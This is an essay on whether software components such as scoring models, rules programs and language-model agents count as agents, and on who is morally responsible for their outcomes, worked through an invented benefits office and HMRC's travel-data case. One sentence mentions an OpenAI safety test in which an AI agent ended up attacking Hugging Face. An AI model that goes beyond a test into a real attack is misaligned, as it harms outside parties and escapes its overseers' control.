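# Software components as actors, and moral responsibility when no author can be identified

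## Software components, actions and responsibility

A software component is a program that does one part of a larger job and passes its output to other programs or to people. For example, one component scores insurance claims, another sorts the scored claims into queues, and a third pays or refuses them. A single clerk once did all of this work, and a customer could name that clerk in a complaint. Philosophers have long asked how doing something differs from merely causing it, and when a person who has done something bad deserves blame. Both questions are harder to answer when a job is divided among several programs and people.

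### What a software agent is

Many of these components are now called agents. A software agent is a program that its makers call an agent, and they use the word loosely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects some of the definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes thermostats. A 1994 definition covers any software components that exchange messages in a shared language. The software company Salesforce uses the word for a system that answers customers without human help. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to endorse a single definition and warned that they use words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation. A program chooses, in this limited sense, whenever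 it selects one of several possible outputs.

Calling a program an "agent" does little to show that it has agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency in a machine than anyone sets for agency in a human being. Agency proper is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely bringing about effects, and an actor is anything that has this capacity. Whether a given program has it depends on further tests.

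The products that made the word "agent" popular rest on a language model, a program that engineers have trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model only produces text, so engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a second program that scans the output for commands (look up this record, send this email), runs them, and feeds the results back in as the model's next input. The loop repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Staufer and colleagues' index included only products that had write access to a computer and could reliably make at least three such calls on outside tools without step-by-step instructions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes systems of this kind as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and open to an environment that includes people. Each property has precedents in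 older software, but the combination of all four in one general-purpose system is new.

Even so, many agents operate as parts of a larger process. Thirteen of the 30 products in the index are business platforms, on which a company typically divides a workflow into steps and assigns an agent to one or more of them. The agent receives a case from the previous step and passes a result to the next.

Descriptions of what an agent does tend to fall into a cycle. In *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) an agent perceives, interprets, plans and acts. In *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) it perceives, processes, decides and executes. (That second definition came out of a ChatGPT prompt run over earlier studies, so it is evidence of how people use the word and not of much else.) The four steps can go by plainer names:

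- sensing, or taking in information;
- representing, or turning that information into a description or an estimate;
- choosing, or selecting one course from several;
- executing, or changing something outside the program.

A *partial agent* is a component that performs some of these steps and not others. An *analytic agent* is a partial agent that only classifies, scores or predicts and passes the result on. These are working definitions, since usage has not settled. In an email filter, the part that estimates the probability that a message is junk is an analytic agent. The part that moves the message to the junk folder if the estimate is high enough is a partial agent but not an analytic one. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often do harm when a person acts on what they produce, while an agent with tools can do harm directly. An analytic agent is like a chatbot in this respect,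 because its output affects no one until another component or a person acts on it.

### Actions, events and operations

A roof tile falling, a printer printing a page and a woman signing a letter are all events, but most people would call only the signing an action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains the difference in steps. A fire that burns a log is active and the log is passive, but the fire does not act in the way ants do when they build a nest. Nor do ants act in the way a person does when going to the shop for a reason. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what raising my arm involves beyond the arm's going up. My arm may also go up if someone tickles me in my sleep, but then I have not raised it.

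The most widely accepted answer comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an intentional action is a bodily movement caused by the person's own reason. For Davidson, a reason consists of a desire and a belief. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes the barber will give him one. He may also want a cream soda, which the barber happens to sell. If it was the desire for a haircut that caused him to go, then that desire explains his visit and the desire for a cream soda does not.

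Davidson was among the first to point out a well-known problem with the theory. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he does not let go on purpose. Some later philosophers reply that the desire or intention must guide the movement while it is under way, not merely start it. Others explain action not by its causes but by its goal, or by the special knowledge people have of what they are doing. On all of these accounts, an action must be connected in the right way with the purposes of the one who acts.

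In Davidson's other much-used example, I flip a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar I didn't know about. He counted this as one action under three descriptions. It is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, but unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. I still alerted the burglar, so a person can do something without meaning to, provided that the same action is intentional under some other description.

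The printer falls somewhere between the tile and the woman. Unlike the falling tile, it can work well or badly, because it has a function. A machine performs an *operation* when it carries out its function, but this does not imply that the machine has a reason for anything. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, mark the distinction with an asterisk. AI systems produce "decisions\*" and "actions\*", while people and institutions make decisions and take actions. The asterisk is useful because English often uses the same verbs for both. "The system suspended the payment" may describe only an operation.

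### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" is even more troublesome because it has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with an invented story about a drunken sea captain, and *Hart on Responsibility* quotes the opening. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" refers to a duty, and the second links him to an outcome. A storm could also be "responsible" for a shipwreck in the second sense, even though it has no duties.

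Porter and colleagues build on Hart's list, and their version, with their two kinds of moral responsibility counted separately, gives five senses.

Someone or something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped to bring it about. Porter and colleagues suggest a test: a cause must be a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. A dropped cigarette, dry curtains and an open window may together be enough to start a house fire. The curtains and window would not be enough without the cigarette, so the cigarette is a cause, though not the only one. By this test, people, storms and programs can all be causes.

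*Role responsibility* means the tasks and duties that come with a position. A lifeguard, for example, is responsible for the swimmers even before anyone is in difficulty. Porter and colleagues accept that software can have tasks in this sense, but not moral or legal duties.

*Answerability.* Someone is answerable for an outcome if it came from their own voluntary agency, so that it makes sense to ask them for their reasons. Such a person is the author of the outcome. (Porter and colleagues call this "attributability", and philosophers attach the word "answerability" to several slightly different ideas.)

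An author is blameworthy, and deserves resentment or a demand for an apology, if they have also fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect people owe one another. A surgeon whose patient dies after a sound decision to operate is answerable for the operation but not to blame.

*Liability* is a duty to pay, repair or submit to a penalty. It can exist without fault, as when an employer has to compensate someone an employee has injured.

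Most of the philosophical argument is about moral responsibility, which includes answerability and blameworthiness. The senses of responsibility partly depend on one another. According to Porter and colleagues, a person is answerable for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, and blameworthy only if they are answerable for it. But causing an outcome does not always make someone answerable, as when a small child causes an accident, and being answerable does not always make someone blameworthy. Porter and colleagues also make causation a condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person can be vicariously responsible, that is, responsible for what somebody else did, without having helped to cause it. Liability is the most loosely tied of the five senses to the rest, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants victims compensated before the arguments about blame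 are settled.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for deserving blame. The person must have had enough control over what they did and must have known enough about it. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these conditions back at least to Aristotle, describing them as a capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and a capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Some philosophers list three conditions because they separate causal influence on the outcome from freedom to choose.

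An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) shows how the knowledge condition can fail. John, who works at a gym, presses a button on the wall that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. It seems wrong to blame John if he mistook the button for a light switch, or if he knew what it did but didn't know that Mary was on the treadmill. In a variation, John knows what the button does and can see Mary, but someone shoves him into the wall and his shoulder hits the button. He then lacks control rather than knowledge, even though his body caused the fall.

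Ignorance does not always excuse John. Perhaps he never bothered to read a sign above the button saying that it started the treadmill, or he threw away the instruction booklet on his first day. Most philosophers think ignorance is a poor excuse when a person is to blame for it. The blame then traces back to the earlier moment when he could have found out, though philosophers disagree about how far back it can go. Some hold that John must have been conscious that he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. Others think this is too lenient and ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen.

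An influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defines control in terms of responsiveness to reasons. A person is in control when they act from a process that would have responded to at least some reasons against the act. People under hypnosis lack control because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. A toddler who presses the button differs from John in another way. John has an excuse this time but is still the sort of being one can blame on other occasions, while the toddler is exempt because nobody can yet reasonably demand better of a child that age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, which sets out both ideas, also describes a minority who reject the usual conditions and think people can be blamed for conduct simply because it reflects their own judgements or character.

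Computers complicate the knowledge condition in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites American judges who considered risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software produced them, partly because the formula was a trade secret. It is unclear whether those judges were more like John with the unmarked button or John with the unread sign.

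### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office illustrates these distinctions. It pays a monthly allowance to low-income families, and four parts of the office handle suspected fraud.

A statistical model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of fraud. A rules program suspends payment on any claim that scores above 0.8. A language-model agent then writes and sends a notice to the family. Finally, a caseworker may reverse any suspension but has 200 cases a day, which leaves two minutes and 24 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. An outside contractor trained the model, and a manager chose the 0.8 threshold.

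One family's claim scores 0.86 because two government databases hold different addresses for them, one out of date. The rules program suspends the payment. The notice is polite and accurate, but it does not mention the addresses because the agent that wrote it received only the instruction to announce a suspension. The caseworker opens the file, sees a high score and nothing obviously wrong, and moves on. The family goes six weeks without money they were entitled to all along.

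In the terms above, the scoring model is an analytic agent because it only takes in the claim and represents it as a number. The rules program is another kind of partial agent. It receives a single number, selects between two outputs and carries out the suspension, but it has no description of the family. The notice-writing agent is harder to classify, because whether a component is partial depends on the task. It may well go through all four steps to produce a letter, but it acts only after the payment has been suspended. Only the caseworker could in principle do everything, from reading the file to restoring the money.

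Real offices come close to this. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used matches between its Child Benefit records and airline data to look for claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. It suspended payments immediately and sent a letter asking for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the outcome.

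In a pilot, experienced staff first looked for signs of a current job in Britain, which cleared 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the full rollout HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. The auditors estimated that 38% of the matches were ineligible claims, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out when HMRC brought the employment check back. Residents of Northern Ireland who had flown out and come home across the land border from Ireland were among the people at risk, because the flight data showed them leaving but not returning. HMRC had appointed no single senior owner for the scheme, and staff took the key decisions at an operational level without enough scrutiny. All of this happened without a language model, through a data match, a changed procedure and a form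 letter.

The causes are easy to identify in the invented office, as in the real one. The score, the threshold and the caseworker's quick glance each count as a cause of the family's six weeks without money. The other senses of "responsible" are much harder to apply. The caseworker had the authority to reverse the suspension but almost no time to find a reason to. The manager who picked 0.8 had never heard of this family, and the contractor never saw the office's caseload. Each can plead a lack of control or knowledge, and if all their excuses hold, the case becomes what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for it. The family could say "the office cut us off", "the computer flagged us" or "the caseworker let it stand", and each version names a different actor before any argument is made. Which part of the office, if any, acted when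 the payment stopped, and whom, if anyone, may the family blame?

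## The difference between having a function and being an agent

The scoring model, the rules program and the notice-writing agent in the benefits office each have a function that a manager could state in a sentence. If a function is all they have, none of them acted when the family's payment stopped, and the actor was a person or some combination of people and programs. Whether any of them is also an agent depends on what a function is and what agency requires, and philosophers disagree about both.

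### Two accounts of function

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright argued that a part's function is an effect of the part that also explains why the part is there. Thumping is an effect of the heart, but it doesn't explain why animals have hearts. *Function and Teleology* illustrates the idea with windscreen wipers, which a manufacturer fits to a car because they clear water. For the heart, natural selection takes the manufacturer's place. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a doctoral dissertation, adds that a part can get its function by being selected over other options because of what it does. For example, if an office tries four fraud models and keeps the one that catches the most fraud, catching fraud becomes that model's function.

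Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there. Its pumping instead explains how the body circulates blood. For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. He imagines a visitor to an ancient ruin who sees a stone casting its shadow on a dial and supposes that a builder put it there to tell the time. The stone actually fell onto a zodiac mosaic when the building collapsed, but local people have told the time by it for centuries, so the visitor is right about its function despite being wrong about why it is there.

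The two accounts can give one program different functions. Suppose the benefits office bought its scoring model to detect fraud. The model finds hardly any, but its scores put the day's claims in an order that caseworkers can get through. On Wright's account, the model's function is still to detect fraud, while on Cummins's, its function within the office's handling of claims is to sort them.

Both accounts allow for malfunction. A wiper that smears the glass is a bad wiper because the manufacturer fitted it to clear water. Malfunction is harder to describe in Cummins's terms, since a part that contributes nothing seems to have no function to fail at. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that this reasoning is deeply flawed and that explanations of Cummins's kind have a use for dysfunction. A mechanic who explains that the pump keeps an engine cool will also explain that the engine overheats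 when the pump is broken.

The family had committed no fraud, so their score of 0.86 was an error. The scoring model may still have worked as the contractor built it, but on out-of-date records. The rules program also worked as designed when it suspended the family. People can truthfully say that a component "failed" or "got it wrong" without implying that it was trying to do anything. For example, a thermometer that reads 39 degrees in a healthy patient is wrong, but nobody thinks it has acted badly.

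### Four tests of agency

Most modern philosophy of action begins with what adults do on purpose. Elizabeth Anscombe held in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional when the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was" shows that the question does not apply. Davidson looked instead to the causes of the movement, but both held that something acts if what it does is intentional under at least one description.

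This test is demanding. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that philosophers who start from intentional human action find it difficult to say what simpler kinds of agency are. So a program that fails the test might still be a simpler kind of agent, as an ant may be.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, began at the other end, with single cells. They set three conditions:

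- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to do it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system itself changes the terms on which it and its environment interact, at least some of the time.
- *Normativity*: it does so according to norms or goals that arise within it, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

The middle condition can be written mathematically. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both, so the relation is symmetrical up to this point. The asymmetry comes from a further equation, Δp = H(S), which holds for a limited time. Here p is one of the conditions that govern the interaction, and it changes as a function of the system's state. For example, nearly the same physics applies to a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it, but the diver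 used their own muscles to start the fall.

Each condition rules out some cases. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but no norm governs the tremors. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the mother supplies it. A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition.

Barandiaran and colleagues also describe the kind of organisation that would meet the conditions. It is a network in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. The system is an agent if it adjusts its interactions with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Living things do this, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not require life and suggest that a self-sustaining set of habits might qualify.

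In *Q&A* (2026), an interview by Franklin and Rachman, the philosopher Christian List describes a third test, which he developed with companies and states in mind. An agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment in pursuit of them. A crowd flowing through a public space does not qualify, whatever patterns it forms. The test does not specify where the goals come from or require the agent to maintain itself.

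*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that an experimenter could in principle carry out. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe exactly will block the water as well as a valve does, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

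Their worked example is a mouse on the middle square of three in a row. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, while one that heads left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is trying to get cheese will start heading left. The mouse would also switch if q stayed at 0.9 but the ice usually carried the mouse the wrong way.

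The experimenter can then find out what the mouse wants by breaking links in the chain from its choice to its position to the cheese. If its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such a procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system, given certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best option available to them, which few real mice or programs do.

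### Applying the tests to the benefits office

The scoring model fails all four tests, at least on its own. It turns a claim into a number, but it has no desire that could give it a reason, it does not maintain itself, and it pursues no goal after training. If the office reversed its policy and paid a bonus to every family scoring above 0.8, the model would still give this family 0.86.

The rules program fails them too. It changes the world by stopping payments, but unlike a thermostat, which keeps the heating on until the room is warm, it never checks whether its actions work. It would keep suspending families' payments even if the suspensions increased fraud instead of reducing it.

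The tests give different results for the notice-writing agent. It has a description of the case in its input and a goal in its instructions. It can write a letter, send it and, if the mail server rejects the address, look for another. It therefore meets List's conditions, provided that a goal supplied by somebody else counts.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that ChatGPT and similar language models fail the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues had set. Such a model lacks individuality because it is not the product of its own activity and is not even directly affected by it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it is not the origin and sustained source of its exchanges with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros call it "a library-that-talks". A model that runs continuously in a loop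 comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition than a chatbot that waits for each question, but the loop does not give it individuality or norms of its own.

Whether the agent acts intentionally is disputed. If the caseworker asks why the letter did not mention the two addresses, the agent will give a reason in fluent prose. But it composes that reason after writing the letter, and the reason may not be what led to the omission. So the agent can answer Anscombe's question even though it is unclear whether the question applies.

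Under the causal test, Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed, and it is easy to tell them in ordinary language. The same is true of a language-model agent. If the office adds to the agent's instructions that families throw away letters longer than a page, the agent will write shorter letters.

One could object that the model inside the agent has not changed. It responds to a different input by the same fixed rule as before, much as a thermostat does when the room gets colder. Whether the new sentence changes the agent's rule or is only another input to it depends on how the investigator draws the diagram.

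The test's result also depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same is true of many programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. Such a program stops adapting once training ends, but training it in a different environment would have produced different behaviour.

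By this reasoning, all three components pass if we count the people and procedures that produced them. The manager would not have chosen a threshold of 0.8 if crossing it led to a bonus. For the scoring model, what the agent aims at depends on which people and procedures we count. Suppose the contractor trained it to match the verdicts in past fraud cases. The training procedure would then respond to a change in how errors were penalised, such as penalising a false accusation ten times as heavily as a missed fraud. It would not respond to a change in what happens to families with high scores, because it does not measure that. Only the people at the contractor and the office could respond to that change. So the model and its training procedure together form an agent that aims at accurate prediction.

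| Test | Scoring model | Rules program | Notice-writing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional under some description | No | No | Disputed |
| Individuality, asymmetry, normativity | No | No | No |
| Representation, goals, interaction | No | No | Yes, if an assigned goal counts |
| Causal test, program alone | No | No | Yes, if news in its input can change its rule |
| Causal test, with training and designers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

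The choice of test therefore hardly matters for the two simpler programs, unless one counts their makers as part of them. It matters a great deal for the notice-writing agent, where much of the disagreement is about whose goal it is to get the letter sent.

### The argument from borrowed goals

The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that so-called AI agents have no agency in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). A thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it, and the words in a book refer to things although the book has no goal of referring to them. In both cases the goals belong to people. Cochrane thinks the same of AI agents, and the argument, applied to software components in general, runs as follows:

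1. Other people set a component's goals.
2. Goals that others have set are not the component's own.
3. An agent must have goals of its own.
4. Therefore a component is not an agent, and has only a function.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

**Do other people set all of a component's goals?** For the rules program, the answer is simply yes, because they set its threshold. A language-model agent is less simple because it works out intermediate steps that nobody specified. Cochrane accepts this, citing an OpenAI safety test that turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But he holds that such sub-goals are meaningless apart from the human aims behind them. Running past a defender has a point only because the footballer wants to score, and scoring has a point only as part of the game.

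The football example shows that a sub-goal gets its point from a larger goal, but Cochrane also needs it to show that the larger goal must have originated with the player. In football it did not, because other people invented the game.

A goal that comes from someone else can still be one's own. A caseworker may try to close 200 files a day because a manager chose that number, but the caseworker is still the one closing them. Barandiaran and colleagues, who are strict about norms, accept that social norms may originate outside a person, because the person internalises them, succeeds or fails at following them, and is affected by the result. They contrast this with a system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside, which they say researchers should not treat as a model of agency.

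A defender of the argument can reply that the caseworker works through the files to meet goals the manager did not set, such as paying the rent, while the notice-writing agent has no such goals.

On one view, an assigned goal is enough for agency if the recipient could refuse it and has their own reason to comply. A conscript ordered to hold a bridge may not care about the bridge, or even about the war. The army's goal has not become the conscript's own in any deep sense, but the conscript still acts, perhaps only to avoid prison.

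Language-model agents refuse some instructions because their makers trained them to. That training alone does not make the refusals borrowed, since soldiers also learn from other people which orders to refuse. Striano similarly argues in *Can artificial agents act?* that holding a machine's builders or trainers responsible for everything it later does, including what they could not readily foresee, would be like holding his parents or schoolteachers responsible for the article he is writing. The comparison shows that being taught a goal does not stop it from being one's own, but it gives no reason to think that the machine has goals at all.

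Evolved animals are a harder case for the premise that a goal set by someone else is not one's own. A spider did not choose to want flies; natural selection produced that goal. One can reply that natural selection is not a person and so has not "set" anything, but this reply does not work for sheepdogs, because breeders deliberately selected collies for herding over many generations. A collie that herds is surely pursuing a goal of its own, and it would be strange if the goal stopped being the dog's because a breeder had wanted the dog to have it.

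Cochrane suggests that genuine agents have goals in order to promote things they care about, and that living things can generate such goals because their mental activity grows out of the work of keeping themselves alive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy. On this view, a goal belongs to a system if the system itself has something to gain or lose by it, wherever the goal came from. The spider starves if it catches nothing, and the caseworker may lose a job, but nothing happens to the notice-writing agent if the letter never goes out.

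This argument is better than the original, and differs from it in not depending on who set the goal. It also does not rule out software as such, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents that are not alive. A program that had to earn money to pay for its own computing, and shut down when it could not, would at least have something to lose. But they would also ask whether its norms arose from its own organisation or from the people who designed the arrangement.

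**Does an agent need goals of its own?** Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman the idea that autonomous agency is the ability to choose one's own goals and plan effectively to achieve them. But a person can act without being very autonomous, for example by carrying out someone else's plan all day without having chosen any of it. List's conditions require only that an agent has goals and pursues them. Davidson's theory is more demanding, because the desire that causes an action has to be the agent's. Anyone who relies on the premise therefore has to say which kind of agency they mean, and if they mean autonomy, the conclusion is only that components are not autonomous.

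### Whether language-model agents have goals of their own

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) avoid these questions by starting from behaviour. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, beginning with everyday observations, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and then inferring the mental capacities this behaviour requires. In their view, answering a question requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intention. The same reasoning would imply that the benefits office's agent, having informed a family of a suspension, knew about the suspension and meant to tell them.

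A true description of how something works at a low level does not rule out other true descriptions of it. A caseworker is a great many cells, for example, but can also be described as an agent. Similarly, a sceptic who says that a language model is "just" a program for predicting text has not shown that no other description applies.

The first step is the weak point, because "answer" and "inform" may describe mere operations. If the agent only informed\* the family, in Porter and colleagues' notation, it does not follow that it intended anything. Cappelen and Dever have to defend taking these verbs literally before drawing conclusions from them, while a critic has to say what the machine lacks that a human has. Cochrane would answer that nothing matters to the machine.

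List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests asking a less ambitious question, whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. (Whether this makes agency depend on the observer is a separate dispute.) The answer differs for the two programs that handled the family's suspension. "It suspends any claim that scores above 0.8" fully explains the rules program, and saying that the program *wants* to stop fraud adds nothing. No rule that short explains the notice-writing agent. If its first email bounces, it may search the file for another address, try the postal service or ask a person for help. The simplest way to predict this behavior is to assume that it is trying to get the letter to the family.

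This is good evidence that such agents have goals, meaning something that guides what they do and stays fixed while the means change, but weak evidence that they care about reaching them. The arguments of 2025 and 2026 often seem to contradict each other because one side is talking about guidance and the other about caring. A language-model agent can plausibly be guided by a goal without caring about reaching it, which would make it an agent on List's account but not on Cochrane's. The scoring model and the rules program are not guided by goals in this sense and do not care about reaching any.

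### Where a component begins and ends

A separate objection is that the tests may have no definite thing to apply to. The notice-writing agent consists of a language model, a page of instructions, a program that runs the loop, access to the case file and a tool for sending letters. The same model may be running for thousands of other customers at the same time, with different instructions. Someone who says "the agent wrote to the family" could mean the model, the model with its instructions, or the whole system.

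Whether the system passes List's test depends on which components it includes. The goal comes from the instructions, the representation from the model and the case file, and the ability to interact from the mail tool. If any of these is missing, the rest fails the test. For example, a language model on a server with no instructions has no goal of writing to anyone.

Kenton and colleagues meet the same difficulty in their own examples. In one common reinforcement learning design, an "actor" program selects actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each will bring. A detailed diagram of this software shows two agents, since the actor aims at a high estimate from the critic and the critic aims at accurate estimates, while a coarser diagram shows one agent, which aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate and say that the level of detail may affect whether one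 finds agents at all. Their method also wrongly assigns all decisions to a single agent when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal. A similar error could occur in an office that used one copy of a model to write letters and another to check them, both towards the same end.

People do not have sharp boundaries either. Swarup notes that agents of many kinds can extend their thinking into their surroundings, which makes the line between an agent and its environment hard to draw. A caseworker who remembers nothing without a notebook is still one caseworker. An unclear boundary does not show that there is no agent, and for many purposes the obvious boundary is good enough. To find out why the letter left out the addresses, one has to look at the model, its instructions and the file together, because a change to any of them could have altered the letter.

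Barandiaran and colleagues see a more basic problem than unclear boundaries, which is that some things are units only because an observer treats them as such. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer can make up a "workplace", but only because someone finds it useful to group them. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that people accord an artefact its identity, while a living thing owns its identity. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some things must therefore draw their own boundaries, as a bacterium does by continually rebuilding its membrane. The mail tool in the benefits office would still work if someone disconnected the language model, and the model would be unaffected by the loss of the mail tool. They are one agent only because an engineer connected them and somebody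 gave the result a name.

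## Whether agency comes in degrees or depends on the observer

The notice-writing agent passed some tests of agency and failed others, and the results depended on which parts were counted and in how much detail they were described. Perhaps "Is it an agent?", like "Is it a big town?", has no plain answer. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, calls the concept plural and dependent on context. That could mean that agency comes in degrees, as size does, that it depends on how someone describes a system, or that it is a status people grant, like a driving licence.

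### Rammert's five levels

The sociologist Werner Rammert thinks that agency comes in degrees. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, sorts technical objects into five levels by how they perform:

- *passive*: something outside moves the object entirely, as with a hammer;
- *semi-active*: one aspect of it works by itself, as in a record player;
- *re-active*: it has a feedback loop, like a heating system that adapts to the temperature;
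- *pro-active*: its programs start themselves, as in a car's stability control;
- *co-operative*: it consists of separate parts that coordinate with one another, as in a smart home.

Brakes can be built at every level of the scale of agency. The simplest brake is a mechanical tool. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and connecting it to a measuring instrument that feeds readings back makes it re-active. The brakes on French and German high-speed trains are pro-active, because they monitor conditions inside and outside the system and start braking by themselves. If the brakes on different wheels also communicate, they are co-operative.

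Rammert does not think all five levels call for the word "agency". For the lowest two, and perhaps the third, he finds a mechanical vocabulary of operations and movements sufficient. Talk of agency becomes useful when parts of a system can behave in more than one way, when their surroundings change what they do, and when some of them look for new information before choosing what to do.

People do not always act at the highest level either. Rammert compares a bank clerk who hands over five 100-euro notes from habit with a cash machine that checks the customer's identity and credit limit while it pays. He says only five per cent of human activities involve reflected intentions, though this figure depends on how one counts activities.

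In the benefits office, the scoring model and the rules program are semi-active because each runs by itself when a claim arrives but has no feedback loop. The notice-writing agent is re-active when it responds to a bounced email and arguably pro-active when it searches for another address. The office does not reach the co-operative level, because its parts pass results along in a fixed order without coordinating. If the notice-writing agent could query the scoring model for the factors that raised the score, the family might at least have learned about the two addresses.

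A single scale of agency is hard to apply to machines that are advanced in one respect and primitive in others. When one of a house's linked smoke alarms detects smoke, it sets off all the others. The alarms communicate, which seems to put them on the co-operative level, but each can only make a noise. Few people would say they have more agency than a car's stability control.

### Seven dimensions instead of one

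In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton avoid this problem by using seven scales. They treat each system as a point in a seven-dimensional space and call its position an agential profile. A motion-sensitive light switch barely registers on these scales because it can only start a fixed response. A sponge larva has no proper nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a similarly low profile.

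Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as we remember how limited they are. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but the current alone would explain the grain's path.

The benefits office's profiles look roughly like this:

| Capacity | Scoring model | Rules program | Notice-writing agent | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
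| Representing its surroundings, itself and its options | The claim only | One number | Case file, instructions and tools | The file, the rules and the day's backlog |
| Having goals and working towards them | None after training | None | Delivering the letter | Several, some of them personal |
| Expecting better or worse results from each option | None | None | Some | Yes |
| Deciding what to do | None | Two options, one fixed rule | Wording and means of delivery | Whether to reverse a suspension |
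| Planning and checking its own progress | None | None | A few steps | Yes, if there is time |
| Learning when results differ from expectations | None after training | None | Within one case | From one case to the next |
| Doing all of this without outside control | Little to exercise | Little to exercise | Within one task | Within the office's rules |

By "expectation", Chai and Railton mean that a system attaches a value to each action it could take. The scoring model has no expectations in this sense, although its whole job is to predict whether a claim is fraudulent. It does not predict what will happen if it outputs 0.86 instead of 0.3. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count programs that recognise handwritten digits, label photographs or predict protein structures as agents, because such programs only predict and categorise. The scoring model is the same kind of program,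 so on their account an analytic agent, taken alone, is not an agent despite its name.

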